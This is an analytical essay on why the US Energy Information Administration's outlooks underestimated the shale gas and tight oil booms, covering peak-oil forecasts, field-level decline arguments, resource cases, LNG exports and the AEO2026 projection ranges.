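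Output from two less exotic sources also fell short of EIA's projections. Companies can push more oil out of an ageing field by injecting carbon dioxide, and AEO2008 projected that output from this technique would rise from 0.35 mb/d in 2006 to 1.3 mb/d in 2030. Excluding this oil, it projected that onshore output outside Alaska would fall from 2.6 to 2.1 mb/d over the same period. Carbon dioxide injection actually yielded roughly 0.3 mb/d in the mid-2010s. EIA also expected deepwater fields in the Gulf of Mexico to produce 2.0 mb/d by 2015, but all federal waters in the Gulf, deep and shallow, produced about 1.5 mb/d that year.

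EIA did allow for new technology in oil, but it expected the wrong kind. I think project size explains much of what happened. A coal-to-liquids plant costs billions of dollars before it produces a barrel, and its owner has to bet on the oil price for decades. A tight oil well cost several million dollars and produced much of its oil in the first few years. Companies could drill a few wells, adjust their methods and drill again, as Mitchell had done in the Barnett.

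### Why many doubted that oil would flow

Petroleum engineers had good reasons to think that fracturing would work for gas but not for oil. Oil molecules are larger than methane molecules, and many passages between the pores of a shale are only nanometres wide. Light oil deep underground is also roughly fifteen times as viscous as the gas there, and by Darcy's law, flow is inversely proportional to viscosity.

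Oil's higher energy content offsets part of this. A barrel of rock space filled with light oil holds about two and a half times as much energy as the same space filled with compressed gas. All else being equal, an oil well would therefore deliver energy at about a sixth the rate of a gas well.

Whether an oil well in such rock is worth drilling depends on prices. In 2005, according to EIA, light oil cost $56.76 a barrel, or nearly $10 per million Btu, and gas cost $8.60 per million Btu. The oil well would have earned about a fifth as much per day as a gas well of the same design. In 2012 oil sold for about $16 per million Btu and gas for $2.75, so the two wells would have earned roughly the same. These are round numbers, and real rocks differ in pressure and permeability, but they show why it could be sensible for an engineer to dismiss the idea in 2005 and for a company to pursue it in 2012.

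EIA projected in AEO2010 that oil would stay unusually expensive relative to gas, but its chart of the price ratio only goes up to 3. The actual ratio in 2012 was nearly 6.

The doubters were also partly right about the rock. The best early results came from places where the oil was light and under high pressure, and often from a more permeable layer next to the shale. Even there, companies usually recovered less than a tenth of the oil in the ground.

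### The Bakken, the Eagle Ford and the Permian

The Bakken consists of two layers of shale with a layer of siltstone and dolomite between them. The shales generated the oil, and some of it seeped into the middle layer. Companies had produced a little Bakken oil since the 1950s. In the late 1980s they drilled horizontal wells into the upper shale without large fracturing treatments, with disappointing results. From 2000, they succeeded in the Elm Coulee field in Montana by drilling along the middle layer and fracturing it. EIA cited this discovery in AEO2007.

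EOG Resources, a Houston company with large holdings of shale gas, took the method to North Dakota and made a major discovery at Parshall in 2006. The following year its chief executive, Mark Papa, concluded that the industry was finding so much shale gas that gas prices would stay low, and began shifting the company towards oil. North Dakota's oil output rose from about 0.1 mb/d in 2005 to 0.3 in 2010 and 1.2 in 2015.

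In the Eagle Ford of southern Texas, companies could move from gas to oil largely by drilling farther north. The formation rises in that direction, and holds dry gas at its deepest, then gas rich in liquids, then oil. Petrohawk Energy drilled the first successful well in 2008, for gas. In April 2010 EOG announced that it had assembled a large position in the oil-bearing part. Within five years, companies were producing well over 1 mb/d of oil from a formation that had yielded almost none.

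The Permian Basin of western Texas and New Mexico came last, although it was one of the country's oldest oil provinces. Its output had fallen to less than 0.9 mb/d by 2007. The basin has several stacked oil-bearing layers, and for some years companies drilled vertical wells through all of them and fractured each in turn. They switched to horizontal wells in large numbers only after 2012. Output was about 1.9 mb/d in 2015, and by 2025 the basin supplied almost half of US crude oil, according to EIA.

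The shift from gas to oil drilling followed prices. Baker Hughes, an oilfield service company that counts active drilling rigs every week, recorded a peak of 1,606 rigs drilling for gas in 2008 and fewer than 200 drilling for oil in mid-2009. Oil rigs outnumbered gas rigs from the spring of 2011, and in October 2014 there were 1,609 oil rigs and about 320 gas rigs. The shale gas boom contributed to the oil boom by supplying the method and by making gas cheap, which gave thousands of trained crews a reason to drill for oil instead.

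### What the Bakken assessments implied

The US Geological Survey estimated in 1995 that companies could recover 151 million barrels from the Bakken with the technology of the day. By the end of 2007 they had produced about 105 million. In April 2008 the survey raised its estimate to 3.65 billion barrels, 24 times as much, with a range of 3.0 to 4.3 billion. In 2013 it estimated 7.4 billion for the Bakken and the Three Forks formation beneath it combined, with a range of 4.4 to 11.4 billion.

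The amount of oil in the rock had changed very little, but companies could now extract a larger fraction of it. Leigh Price, a geochemist at the U.S. Geological Survey, had estimated in an unpublished 1999 paper that the Bakken had generated more than 400 billion barrels. The survey's 2008 assessment of recoverable oil drew on the results at Elm Coulee and the first wells in North Dakota.

A forecaster who accepted the 2008 estimate would still not have foreseen the boom. Spread evenly over thirty years, 3.65 billion barrels comes to 0.33 mb/d, a useful but modest addition to national output of 5 mb/d. The national resource estimate was large enough to allow higher output. AEO2006 listed 147 billion barrels of technically recoverable oil, and the country has since produced less than half of that. As with gas, the more important unknown was how fast companies would drill.

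### Peak oil

While EIA was projecting flat output, its most vocal critics, the peak-oil school, thought the agency was far too optimistic. They believed world production would soon peak and then decline, whatever the price.

Their case began with the United States. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, assumed that annual output depends on how much of the total a country has already produced. A standard form of the model is

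P = r × Q × (1 − Q / U)

where P is annual output, Q all the oil produced so far, U all the oil that the country will ever produce, and r the rate of growth at the start. Output rises while little of the oil is gone, peaks when Q is half of U, and then falls. For the states other than Alaska, with U at 200 billion barrels, Hubbert expected a peak around 1970. US output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 mb/d, and the price shocks of the 1970s failed to bring it back. Even Alaska's giant Prudhoe Bay field only interrupted the decline.

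By the 2000s, other evidence besides the one successful forecast supported the argument. Companies have to find oil before they can produce it, and worldwide discoveries had peaked in the 1960s. Most output came from old giant fields, and more drilling could not return a declining field to its earlier output. If scarcity were only a matter of price, new supply should have appeared when oil prices rose several-fold between 2003 and 2008, but conventional production responded little.

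*Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (Dittmar 2016), a paper sympathetic to the peak oil school, compares the school's forecasts with the outcome. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote in 1998 that world crude output would peak at about 71 mb/d around 2005 and fall to about 60 by 2015. Conventional output instead levelled off at about 72 mb/d and stayed there. For all liquid fuels in 2015, the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO) forecast 75 mb/d in its early newsletters and 85 in 2006, while the International Energy Agency forecast 105 in 2001 and 99 in 2006. Actual production was about 93 mb/d, almost midway between the two organizations' forecasts.

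Hubbert's successors treated the decline in United States oil output as permanent, and they had reason to, since output had fallen in most years for nearly four decades. The weak point in their forecasts was U, the total amount of oil that would ever be recovered. They estimated it from past discoveries and output, which reflect the techniques of their time, so their estimates left out oil that a new technique could extract from a different kind of rock. The states outside Alaska, with their offshore waters, have now produced well over 200 billion barrels.

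After the boom, defenders of peak oil replied that their forecasts had concerned conventional oil only. Dittmar adds that they had correctly predicted the end of oil below $30 a barrel and the steep decline in Western Europe, and suggests that poor public data on reserves, rather than the method, may explain the errors. The forecasters were right about the old fields. In Dittmar's figures, US conventional output fell from an average of 4.6 mb/d in 2009–2011 to 4.3 in 2012–2014, while tight oil rose from 0.9 to 3.2. But they had warned the public of a shortage, and tight oil meets the same demand as conventional oil.

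A second reply was that tight oil would soon peak as well, because its wells decline so fast. In 2013 the Canadian geoscientist David Hughes expected it to peak at about 2.3 mb/d in 2017, but output passed that level almost at once. Dittmar's own model projected 8.2 mb/d of oil in 2020, with 4.5 from tight oil and 3.7 from conventional oil. Despite the pandemic, actual output that year was 11.3 mb/d.

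### The forecasts catch up

Official forecasts for oil began to change in 2012, about a year after those for gas. Early in 2011, EIA told a Senate committee in its short-term outlook that it still expected supply from all non-OPEC countries to grow by less than 0.1 mb/d a year through 2012. US crude output alone grew by more than 0.8 mb/d in 2012.

In the first AEO2012 results, released in January 2012, EIA made tight oil a main driver of growth for the first time in these editions, along with the deepwater Gulf. It projected that output would rise from 5.5 mb/d in 2010 to 6.7 in 2020, a level that annual output passed in 2013. Truckinginfo's *DOE Evaluates Future Energy Scenarios* reported EIA's warning that output could vary significantly because the technology was still at an early stage.

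The International Energy Agency went further in November 2012. Its *World Energy Outlook 2012* projected that the United States would overtake Saudi Arabia as the largest oil producer by around 2020 and that North America would become a net exporter around 2030. Newspapers treated this as a sensation, but US output grew faster than projected. In the report, output including gas liquids rises from 8.1 mb/d in 2011 to 11.1 mb/d in 2020. Companies passed that level in 2014, six years early.

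### Why gas did not serve as a warning

EIA responded to the gas boom with the three shale gas cases of AEO2010, but it published no similar case for tight oil.

The physical doubts partly explain this, and they were reasonable until about 2008. They are a weaker excuse for AEO2010, in which EIA listed horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing among the advances that had raised domestic oil output and reversed its long decline. In the same chapter, EIA projected that long-term growth in onshore oil would come mainly from carbon dioxide injection, with additional contributions from the Bakken and oil shale.

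The output figures also showed little sign of a boom. Crude production rose in 2009, but mainly because new deepwater fields had started up, so the national total seemed to confirm EIA's existing view of the Gulf. Tight oil production was still under 1 million barrels per day. Earlier projections for 2010 had been too high, so recent errors were no reason to raise the upper end of the projected range.

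Outside criticism also pushed the EIA in the wrong direction, toward lower oil projections. An investor blog, AltEnergyStocks, complained that a "presumption of oil plenty" had marred AEO2010. If the EIA mainly heard this objection, it had little reason to add a case with twice as much American oil.

EIA could still have run such a case with little effort by applying shale gas's average growth rate of 48 percent a year to tight oil. Tight oil would then have grown from 0.9 mb/d in 2010 to 4.3 mb/d in 2014, and with conventional output flat at 4.6 mb/d, the total would have been 8.9 mb/d. Actual production was 8.8 mb/d. The match is partly luck, because one more year of the same growth gives 11.0 mb/d for 2015, well above the actual 9.4 mb/d. This would have been a reckless central forecast in 2010, but as the top of a range it would have been more useful than any projection EIA published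 that year.

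## Wider ranges and further surprises, 2012 to 2026

In AEO2013, EIA added a case with abundant American oil, which earlier editions had lacked. This High Oil and Gas Resource case projected crude output of about 10 mb/d from 2020 to 2040. In the Reference case of the same edition, output peaked at 7.5 mb/d in 2019 and fell to 6.1 mb/d by 2040, according to EIA's *AEO2013 Early Release Overview*.

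### What the resource cases change

The High Resource cases change several factors together, whereas the shale cases of AEO2010 to AEO2012 mostly varied one at a time. EIA's *Tight oil-driven production growth reduces need for U.S. oil imports* (2014) lists the assumptions for AEO2014. Each shale or tight oil well yields 50 percent more over its life, and companies drill wells twice as densely. Recovery per well then rises by 1 percent a year. The case also adds tight oil deposits not yet identified and larger resources in Alaska and offshore.

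The effects of these changes multiply, so twice as many wells, each yielding 1.5 times as much, would triple the oil from a given area. EIA assumed a smaller increase because wells drilled close together partly drain the same rock. The annual gain of 1 percent adds about 28 percent after 25 years.

EIA also ran a Low Resource case, but it thought tight oil output was more likely to exceed expectations than to fall short of them. Output had risen from less than 1 mb/d in 2010 to more than 3 mb/d in the second half of 2013. EIA still listed well decline, well lifespan, the area each well drains and the extent of the productive rock as open questions.

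Without the resource cases, the oil range would have stayed narrow. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2013* (2013) projected 2020 crude output of about 7.1 mb/d in the low oil price case and about 7.8 mb/d in the high one. In the tables for the same edition, the low and high economic growth cases differ by only about 0.02 mb/d.

### Three editions against the outcome

The table compares projections from three editions with actual output. The AEO2014 Reference figures come from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2014* (2014). The AEO2021 figures come from tables headed EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), but the tables' source notes identify them as AEO2021 model runs. Values marked ≈ are converted from energy units, and a dash marks an omitted figure.

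| Edition and case | Crude 2020, mb/d | Crude 2025 | Crude 2030 | Gas 2020, Tcf | Gas 2025 | Gas 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2013 Reference | ≈7.5 | – | ≈6.3 | ≈26.6 | – | ≈29.8 |
| AEO2013 High Resource | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 | – | – | – |
| AEO2014 Reference | ≈9.5 | ≈9.0 | ≈8.3 | ≈29.1 | ≈31.9 | ≈34.4 |
| AEO2014 High Resource | 11.3 (2019) | – | – | – | – | – |
| AEO2021 Low Supply | – | – | ≈10.3 | – | – | ≈31.4 |
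| AEO2021 Reference | – | – | ≈13.5 | – | – | ≈37.9 |
| AEO2021 High Supply | – | – | ≈17.4 | – | – | ≈43.4 |
| Outcome | 11.3 | 13.6 | | 33.8 | 39.3 | |

Both early High Resource cases projected too little oil. Output in 2025 was 36 percent higher than in the AEO2013 case. In 2019 companies produced about 12.3 mb/d, 9 percent more than the AEO2014 case projected. That case nearly matched output in 2020, but only because the pandemic cut production that year. It projected 13.3 mb/d in the mid-2030s, and actual output passed that level in 2025.

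The Reference cases missed by much more. Crude output in 2025 was about 50 percent above the AEO2014 Reference projection, and gas output was 23 percent above it. The new cases did improve the outlooks, because planning for the AEO2014 High Resource case would have roughly prepared a company for the next decade's oil output, and no case in AEO2010 would have done that.

The AEO2021 range still contains the outcome for both fuels, although output of both had reached the Reference projections for 2030 by 2025. Gas is closer to exceeding the range. Its output grew by about 3 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, and another five years at that rate would bring it to 45.7 Tcf in 2030, above the High Supply case. Oil output would have to grow by more than a quarter between 2025 and 2030 to exceed its High Supply case.

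### The Monterey Shale

EIA's largest overestimate was for California's Monterey Shale. In 2011 it published a report by the consultancy INTEK estimating that companies could recover 15.4 billion barrels of oil there, nearly two-thirds of the report's total for shale oil. INTEK multiplied an area of 1,752 square miles by 16 wells per square mile and 550,000 barrels per well. The Monterey had few modern shale wells to support any of these three figures.

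EIA later used an estimate of 13.7 billion barrels for California's Monterey shale, then cut it by 96 percent, to 0.6 billion, in May 2014. Before that cut, a University of Southern California study had projected that developing the shale could bring the state up to 2.8 million jobs by 2020. In 2015 the US Geological Survey's mean estimate for the deep Monterey rock of the San Joaquin Basin was even lower, at 21 million barrels.

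The source rock was rich in oil, but movements of the earth's crust in California had folded and broken it, so companies couldn't run a long horizontal well through an even layer as they did in North Dakota. Much of the oil had also escaped long ago into conventional fields.

The cut had little effect on national output, whose growth came from other states. Meanwhile, resource estimates for the Permian Basin rose. The Geological Survey estimated 20 billion barrels in one formation on the eastern side of the basin in 2016, and 46 billion in the rocks of the western side in 2018.

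### What Hughes got right

David Hughes, whose forecast of a 2017 peak in tight oil appears above, had challenged the Monterey estimate in *Drilling California* in December 2013, five months before EIA cut the estimate. He used production data to conclude that existing wells would probably recover a third or less of what INTEK had assumed.

In *Drilling Deeper* (2014), Hughes applied the same approach to seven tight oil and seven shale gas fields, which supplied nearly 90 percent of the country's output of each. He found that a typical well lost 60 to 90 percent of its initial output within three years. Without new wells, output would fall by 45 percent in a year across the Bakken and by 38 percent across the Eagle Ford. He expected tight oil and shale gas output each to peak before 2020, barring major new discoveries, and then fall far below EIA's projections.

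The argument rests on simple arithmetic. If a field loses a fraction d of its output each year, and new wells add N, output levels off at roughly

Q = N / d

With a yearly decline rate (d) of 0.4 and new wells adding 0.5 mb/d a year (N), output stops growing at 1.25 mb/d, however long companies keep drilling at that pace. Hughes reasoned that N would eventually shrink because companies drill the best areas ("sweet spots") first. Wells elsewhere yield less, so the industry must drill ever more of them to keep output level.

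His measurements of decline were sound, and several fields followed his forecast. The Eagle Ford has not regained its 2015 peak. The Barnett and the Fayetteville, which he said were already past their peaks, kept declining. He was also right to work field by field, because a national total can be badly misleading when one untested formation dominates it, as happened with the Monterey estimate.

The national forecast failed because N kept growing. Companies drilled longer horizontal sections, pumped more sand and learned where to place wells, so each well added more output. In the Permian, they could also drill into several layers of rock. The Haynesville, another field that Hughes counted as declining, later set new records. In *EIA: US natural gas production to hit record highs in 2026-27*, Casey reports that EIA expects the field's production to grow by another 1.2 billion cubic feet a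 day in 2026 and 1.6 billion in 2027. Hughes's exception for major new discoveries does not excuse the forecast's failure, because the Permian was an old oil province and his study included it.

Hughes also thought EIA's projections were too high, but they were far too low. EIA itself used the same sweet-spot argument to explain why output in the AEO2013 Reference case declines after about 2020.

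### Cheap oil and the end of the export ban

The fall in oil prices that began in mid-2014 severely tested the decline argument. The US benchmark dropped from more than $100 a barrel to less than $30 in early 2016, as supply exceeded demand and OPEC, the exporters' group, declined to cut output. American companies idled four-fifths of their oil rigs.

Annual crude production fell by only 6 percent, from 9.4 mb/d in 2015 to 8.8 mb/d in 2016, a slower fall than one would expect from Hughes's decline rates. Companies kept their remaining rigs in the best areas, finished wells they had drilled earlier and paid their contractors less. New deepwater fields in the Gulf also added output.

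Oil production passed its old record in 2018, when prices were much lower than before the collapse, which is hard to explain without a lasting drop in costs. Before that, sceptics could fairly say that concentrating on the best areas raises average output per well for a while without any real progress.

In December 2015, Congress ended restrictions that had blocked most crude exports since the 1970s. Many Gulf Coast refineries were built for heavy crude, while shale wells produce light crude, so sellers had often accepted a discount at home. Crude exports grew from about 0.5 million barrels per day in 2015 to 3 million in 2019 and about 4 million in 2024.

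EIA's Reference case assumes current law, so it did not include this change. The rule is reasonable for a statistical agency, since the alternative is to guess what Congress will do. However, a change in supply could lead to a change in the law. The restrictions dated from a time of scarcity, and the boom gave producers both the oil to export and a strong reason to lobby for permission. A case that doubled the resource but kept the old trade rules therefore left out a likely consequence of its own assumption.

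EIA therefore also projected that net petroleum imports would last longer than they did. In AEO2013's Low/No Net Imports case, which used favourable assumptions about both supply and demand, net imports of liquid fuels ended in the mid-2030s, but they actually ended in late 2019. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) notes that every Reference case from AEO1998 to AEO2018 projected that the United States would still be a net importer of petroleum in 2020.

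The pandemic then reduced oil output faster than any earlier fall in prices had, though gas output barely changed. Monthly oil production fell from nearly 13 mb/d in early 2020 to below 10 mb/d in May, after the benchmark price briefly dropped below zero. Annual oil output did not pass its 2019 level until 2023.

### LNG exports

In AEO2012, EIA assumed that LNG exports would reach 2.2 billion cubic feet a day in 2019. In 2025 they averaged 14.9 billion, or about 5.4 Tcf over the year, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). The United States became the world's largest LNG exporter in 2023, a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine left European buyers looking for other suppliers.

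Pipelines carried most of the country's gas exports until 2020. In 2024 they still delivered more than 9 billion cubic feet a day to Mexico and Canada, or 43 percent of all gas exports.

Producers could sell extra gas overseas, an outlet that the rapid technology cases of AEO2006 and AEO2008 lacked. LNG exports accounted for about two-fifths of the growth in US gas output from 2016 to 2025.

EIA predicted the shift to net gas exports better than it predicted their size. EIA's *Most natural gas production growth is expected to come from shale gas* (2016) reports that in the AEO2016 Reference case, the United States becomes a net gas exporter by 2018, which happened in 2017. Net exports in the same projection grow to 7.5 Tcf in 2040, but actual net exports had already reached 5.8 Tcf in 2025.

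EIA's price projection was further off. In 2016 it projected that gas would cost about $5 per million Btu by the mid-2020s, in 2015 dollars. The 2025 average was $3.52, a little over half the projected price after adjusting for inflation. Gas stayed cheaper than projected even as exports grew.

### EIA's own comparison of the cases

EIA's retrospectives had long covered only the Reference cases. Their average errors for 1994 to 2021 were 19.4 percent for crude output and 11.3 percent for dry gas, and both projections were more often too low than too high. The average error for net petroleum imports was 487.5 percent, but this figure means little because actual net imports had fallen close to zero, so even a small miss produced a large percentage error.

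The March 2026 edition was the first to examine the side cases too. EIA released it with a data file and viewer for selected results from most cases since 2005. An earlier version of the viewer, *dash-benchmark* (2024), had covered AEO2005 to AEO2023.

EIA concludes that dry gas production grew faster than projected in nearly all cases from the late 2000s, and in some years exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case. EIA does not specify the years or the editions. The most obvious candidates are 2018 and 2019, when output rose by a total of 6.6 Tcf, more than it had risen in the previous six years.

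The retrospective makes two claims about oil that are hard to reconcile. It says that the High and Low Supply cases "generally bounded actual outcomes", but also that even the projections with larger resources and faster progress underestimated the growth in output and the fall in net imports. The first claim fits AEO2021 so far, while the second fits AEO2013 and AEO2014, whose High Resource cases were both too low by 2019.

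The "generally bounded" result is also weaker than it sounds. The older outlooks had no combined supply cases of this kind, so they could not fail the test, and the oil ranges they did publish failed to contain actual production. Recent editions started from a much higher level of output and can be checked against only a few years of results. A fair test would compare editions the same number of years after publication. The two early High Resource cases that are now more than a decade old both failed to bound oil production.

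### The 2026 outlooks

AEO2026, released in April 2026, has a central case and ten side cases. EIA renamed the central case from the Reference case to the Counterfactual Baseline, without changing the method, because users had often mistaken the Reference case for EIA's most likely or preferred future.

In the High Oil and Gas Supply case, each shale or tight oil well recovers 50 percent more than in the baseline, undiscovered resources in Alaska and offshore are 50 percent larger, and technology improves 50 percent faster. In the Low case, all three are 50 percent below the baseline.

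| Projection for 2050 | 2025 outcome | Low Supply | Most cases | High Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil, mb/d | 13.6 | 6.4 | 12.4–12.7 | 18.7 |
| Dry gas, billion cubic feet a day | 107 | 82 | 133–151 | 174 |
| Dry gas, Tcf a year | 39.3 | ≈29.9 | ≈48.5–55.1 | ≈63.5 |

These ranges are much wider than those from before the boom. The crude range in AEO2026 spans nine-tenths of current output, while the range in AEO2006, which also projected about 25 years ahead, spanned less than a fifth. For gas, the span has grown from about 30 to 86 percent of current output. The two supply cases account for nearly all of the width for oil, since most of the other cases fall within 0.3 mb/d of each other.

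Even at the top of the range, gas output would grow by only 2 percent a year until 2050, half the average rate from 2005 to 2025. The range also extends further below the main group of gas cases than above it, whereas in 2014 EIA saw more upside than downside for tight oil.

EIA again expects companies to use up their "prime acreage" and move to land where wells cost more or recover less, with technology offsetting part of the loss. This may well prove right this time, since there are now far more wells from which to judge the rock. But Hughes made much the same argument in 2013, and output has roughly doubled since then.

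LNG exports more than double in most cases, to between 29.6 and 37.9 billion cubic feet a day in 2050. Part of the increase comes from a change in the model. EIA replaced outdated assumptions about LNG sold without fixed destinations, and the new method makes American gas more competitive. In the Low Supply case, gas costs more than $10 per million Btu, exports decline, and companies use only 40 to 50 percent of their export capacity after 2030. Owners of export terminals would then face the same problem Cheniere faced with its import terminal in 2008.

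Even the short-term forecasts changed quickly in 2026. In February, before the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, EIA forecast in its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) that crude output would fall from 13.6 mb/d in 2026 to 13.3 in 2027, and that Brent, the international benchmark, would be $53 a barrel in 2027. A month later EIA raised its 2027 output forecast to 13.8 mb/d, according to Oil & Energy's *Post Iran Incursion Short Term Energy Outlook*. By July the forecast was 14.2. In August EIA expected Brent to average about $85 in the third quarter and $69 in 2027. It expected LNG exports to average 16.5 billion cubic feet a day in the third quarter.

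AEO2026 assumes that Brent stays below $70 a barrel (in 2025 dollars) until 2030, and at that price crude output declines in nearly all of its cases. If companies do produce 14.2 mb/d in 2027, output will exceed most of the published cases less than two years after their release.

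## Why the ranges were too narrow, and whether past errors would have widened them

The wide ranges in recent outlooks come from cases in which EIA changes resources, recovery per well and the pace of technological progress together. Before the boom, EIA mostly changed one or two assumptions at a time, and by modest amounts. NEMS already included shale gas and its cost in those years, but EIA ran no case in which that cost fell quickly.

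### Fifty percent of a small number

In the technology cases of AEO2006, EIA assumed progress 50 percent faster or slower than in the Reference case, which used historical rates. Because those annual rates were small, changing them by half had only a modest effect. Suppose, for illustration, that technology cuts the cost of producing gas by 1 percent a year in the Reference case. After 25 years, the cost is 0.99²⁵, or 78 percent of what it was. With progress 50 percent faster, it is 0.985²⁵, or 69 percent. Gas is then only about 12 percent cheaper than in the Reference case.

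Mitchell's switch to slick water helped lower the break-even price of a vertical Barnett well from $3.10 to $1.90 in a few years, based on the rough figures given earlier. At 1.5 percent a year, that 39 percent cut would have taken 32 years.

EIA knew that technology could do more than trim costs. In the same chapter, it noted that recent techniques had made unconventional deposits profitable, whereas fifty years earlier the industry could exploit only conventional ones. But the side cases represented this shift to a different kind of rock as a slightly steeper or flatter trend.

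EIA also varied its resource assumption little. In the AEO2006 price cases, it raised or lowered the unproved gas resource by 15 percent, or about 170 Tcf. Between AEO2010 and AEO2011, it raised its estimate for shale alone by 480 Tcf. But a larger resource alone would not have been enough to project the boom, because AEO2006 already assumed more than twice as much gas as the country produced from 2005 to 2025 and overstated the price needed to produce it.

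EIA set the range for coal differently, basing it on how much growth rates in coal mining and railways had varied since 1980. According to EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2008*, miners' productivity grows by 0.6 percent a year in the Reference case and 3.7 percent in the low-cost case, and falls by 3.0 percent a year in the high-cost case. After 22 years at these rates, from 2009 to 2030, productivity is nearly double the Reference level in the low-cost case and less than half of it in the high-cost case. If EIA had instead made coal's progress 50 percent faster, as it did for gas, productivity in 2030 would have been only 7 percent above the Reference level.

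So the agency was using historical data to build wider cases for another fuel. I doubt that applying this method to gas would have captured the whole shale boom, since the gas record had no comparable episode, but it would have produced a wider range than the 50 percent rule. The agency also used a narrow rule for renewables. In the High Renewables case described in EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2006*, most renewable energy is only 10 percent cheaper in 2030 than in the Reference case.

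### Why output hardly moved

When EIA did vary its price assumptions, LNG imports absorbed most of the resulting change in consumption. In the high-price case of AEO2006, consumption in 2030 is 2.9 Tcf lower than in the Reference case, and LNG imports are 2.5 Tcf lower. In the low-price case, consumption is 4.2 Tcf higher and LNG imports are 3.0 Tcf higher. American producers therefore have nearly the same market in each case, and their output in 2030 ranges only from 20.8 to 21.4 Tcf.

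Most of the variation in projected gas demand came from power stations, because their owners can switch between gas and coal. Switching fuels is harder in homes, shops, factories and vehicles, so EIA projected in its AEO2008 price cases that gas use outside power stations in 2030 would range only from 17.6 to 18.1 Tcf.

The LNG cases show how strongly domestic output responded to price, because EIA set their import levels directly. In the low LNG case of AEO2006, the wellhead price in 2030 is 7 percent higher than in the Reference case and output is 6 percent higher. In the high LNG case, the price is 10 percent lower and output is 8 percent lower. Each 1 percent change in price therefore corresponds to a change of about 0.8 percent in output.

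Extrapolating that relationship far beyond the cases gives a rough idea of the price at which NEMS would have projected the actual output. Production of 39.3 Tcf, the 2025 figure, would have required a wellhead price of about $13 in 2004 dollars. At the actual 2025 price, about $2 in the same dollars, the relationship gives an output of about 9 Tcf. Both numbers are too rough to take literally, but the gap is so large that no plausible change in demand, oil prices or LNG supply could have closed it without much cheaper production.

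### One assumption at a time

Even modest changes can produce a wide range if they occur together. Suppose that gas output depends on four independent factors, and that a plausible error in each one moves output by 2 Tcf. Changing them one at a time gives a range of 2 Tcf on either side of the central case. But in reality all four can be wrong at once. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical combined size is

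√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 Tcf

which is already twice the published range. If all four happen to favour higher output, the total is 8 Tcf.

The factors behind the shale boom were linked because the same techniques lowered the cost of producing gas from a well, increased the amount of gas counted as recoverable, and made more land worth drilling. Errors in projecting these factors would therefore add up, so the right range was probably closer to the sum of the individual errors than to the square root of the sum of their squares.

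An EIA presentation lists separate AEO2008 side cases for rapid technology, high LNG supply and low commodity costs. It labels only one gas case as combined, and that case pairs high demand with low supply. As noted earlier, EIA did not build a similar combined case for abundant supply. Users could not build one by adding up the published cases, because faster technological progress adds more supply when there is more rock to apply it to.

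### Catching up every year

EIA also updated the model to fit recent data, but this helped less than one might expect. Its *Documentation of the Oil and Gas Supply Module* (2007) lists the changes for AEO2007, including new estimates of onshore costs, finding rates and drilling levels for unconventional gas. The next year's edition lists new drilling and operating costs and, again, new drilling levels for unconventional gas.

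Such updates correct a projection's starting point but do little to correct its slope, because one more year of data barely changes a long-run average. In the mid-2000s they may even have pushed the projections the wrong way, since the industry's costs were rising and the new wells had not yet raised output.

The larger change came with AEO2011, for which EIA's *Oil and Gas Supply Module Documentation* lists separate resource assumptions for each play (a group of deposits with similar geology). EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2023* (2023) states that the agency re-estimates wells' initial output and rate of decline every year. The projections now reflect better wells soon after companies drill them, but still do not anticipate them.

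### A missing variable or a compounding error?

There are two different ways for a model like NEMS to miss by this much. In the first, something outside the model changes the outcome:

y = f(x) + e + z

Here y is the outcome, x is everything the modellers include, e is ordinary random error, and z is the effect of whatever they leave out. If z is nearly zero for decades and then becomes large, the model's good record until then gives no warning. Writers on risk call such an event a "black swan".

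In the second, the modellers have included the right things, but a small error in one of them grows through feedback. Learning in drilling is an example. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in the number of wells lowers costs by b percent through practice, and that a 1 percent fall in costs leads companies to drill e percent more wells. An initial cost reduction then produces more drilling, which produces further reductions, and the total is the initial cut multiplied by

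1 / (1 − b × e)

With b at 0.2 and e at 2, the multiplier is 1.7. With e at 4, it is 5. When e reaches 5, the formula has no finite answer, and growth continues until something else stops it. These values are invented, but they show why a modest error about how companies respond to costs can lead to an enormous error about output. A modeller may know all the mechanisms and still be unable to tell whether the industry is above or below that threshold.

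The errors seem to have compounded over time rather than come from a single bad year. AEO2008's figure for 2007 was 1.4 percent too low, and its figures for the next six years were too low by 4.9, 6.5, 9.5, 15.9, 19.3 and 20.1 percent. In AEO2006, EIA projected growth of about 1 percent a year from 2005 to 2013, but actual growth was 3.8 percent a year. That gap of 2.8 percentage points, repeated for eight years, accounts for that edition's entire error.

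The growth rate has a much stronger effect for shale alone. Shale output was about 0.74 Tcf in 2005. If it had grown 19 percent a year, the average of the previous five years, it would have reached 4.2 Tcf in 2015. Growth of 25 percent a year gives 6.9 Tcf, 30 percent gives 10.2, and 35 percent gives 14.9, close to the actual figure of roughly 15.

However, a new technique that spreads gradually from field to field would produce the same smooth pattern of errors, so the pattern cannot rule out a missing variable. Learning by practice also seems too weak to be the main feedback. Pirrong's median estimate, cited above, is that practice added 19 percent to the growth in gas output. Much of the rest came from companies using the method in new shales and drilling longer wells, which a learning curve fitted to the Barnett alone would not have included.

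I think both descriptions are right, for different years. Until about 2003, cheap gas from horizontal shale wells was effectively a missing variable, because nobody had shown that it was possible outside a small area. By 2008 it was a known source growing at an uncertain rate. A modeller can easily widen a range by adding a side case in which a known source grows faster, but cannot write one for a source nobody has thought of.

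### Was the boom unforeseeable?

As argued earlier, the breakthrough of the late 1990s may well have been unforeseeable. The size of the boom was also unforeseeable, at least to forecasters preparing an outlook in 2005. In the preface to AEO2008, EIA described its projections as "business-as-usual trend estimates, given known technology", and a forecaster with that task will not base the central projection on an unproven technique.

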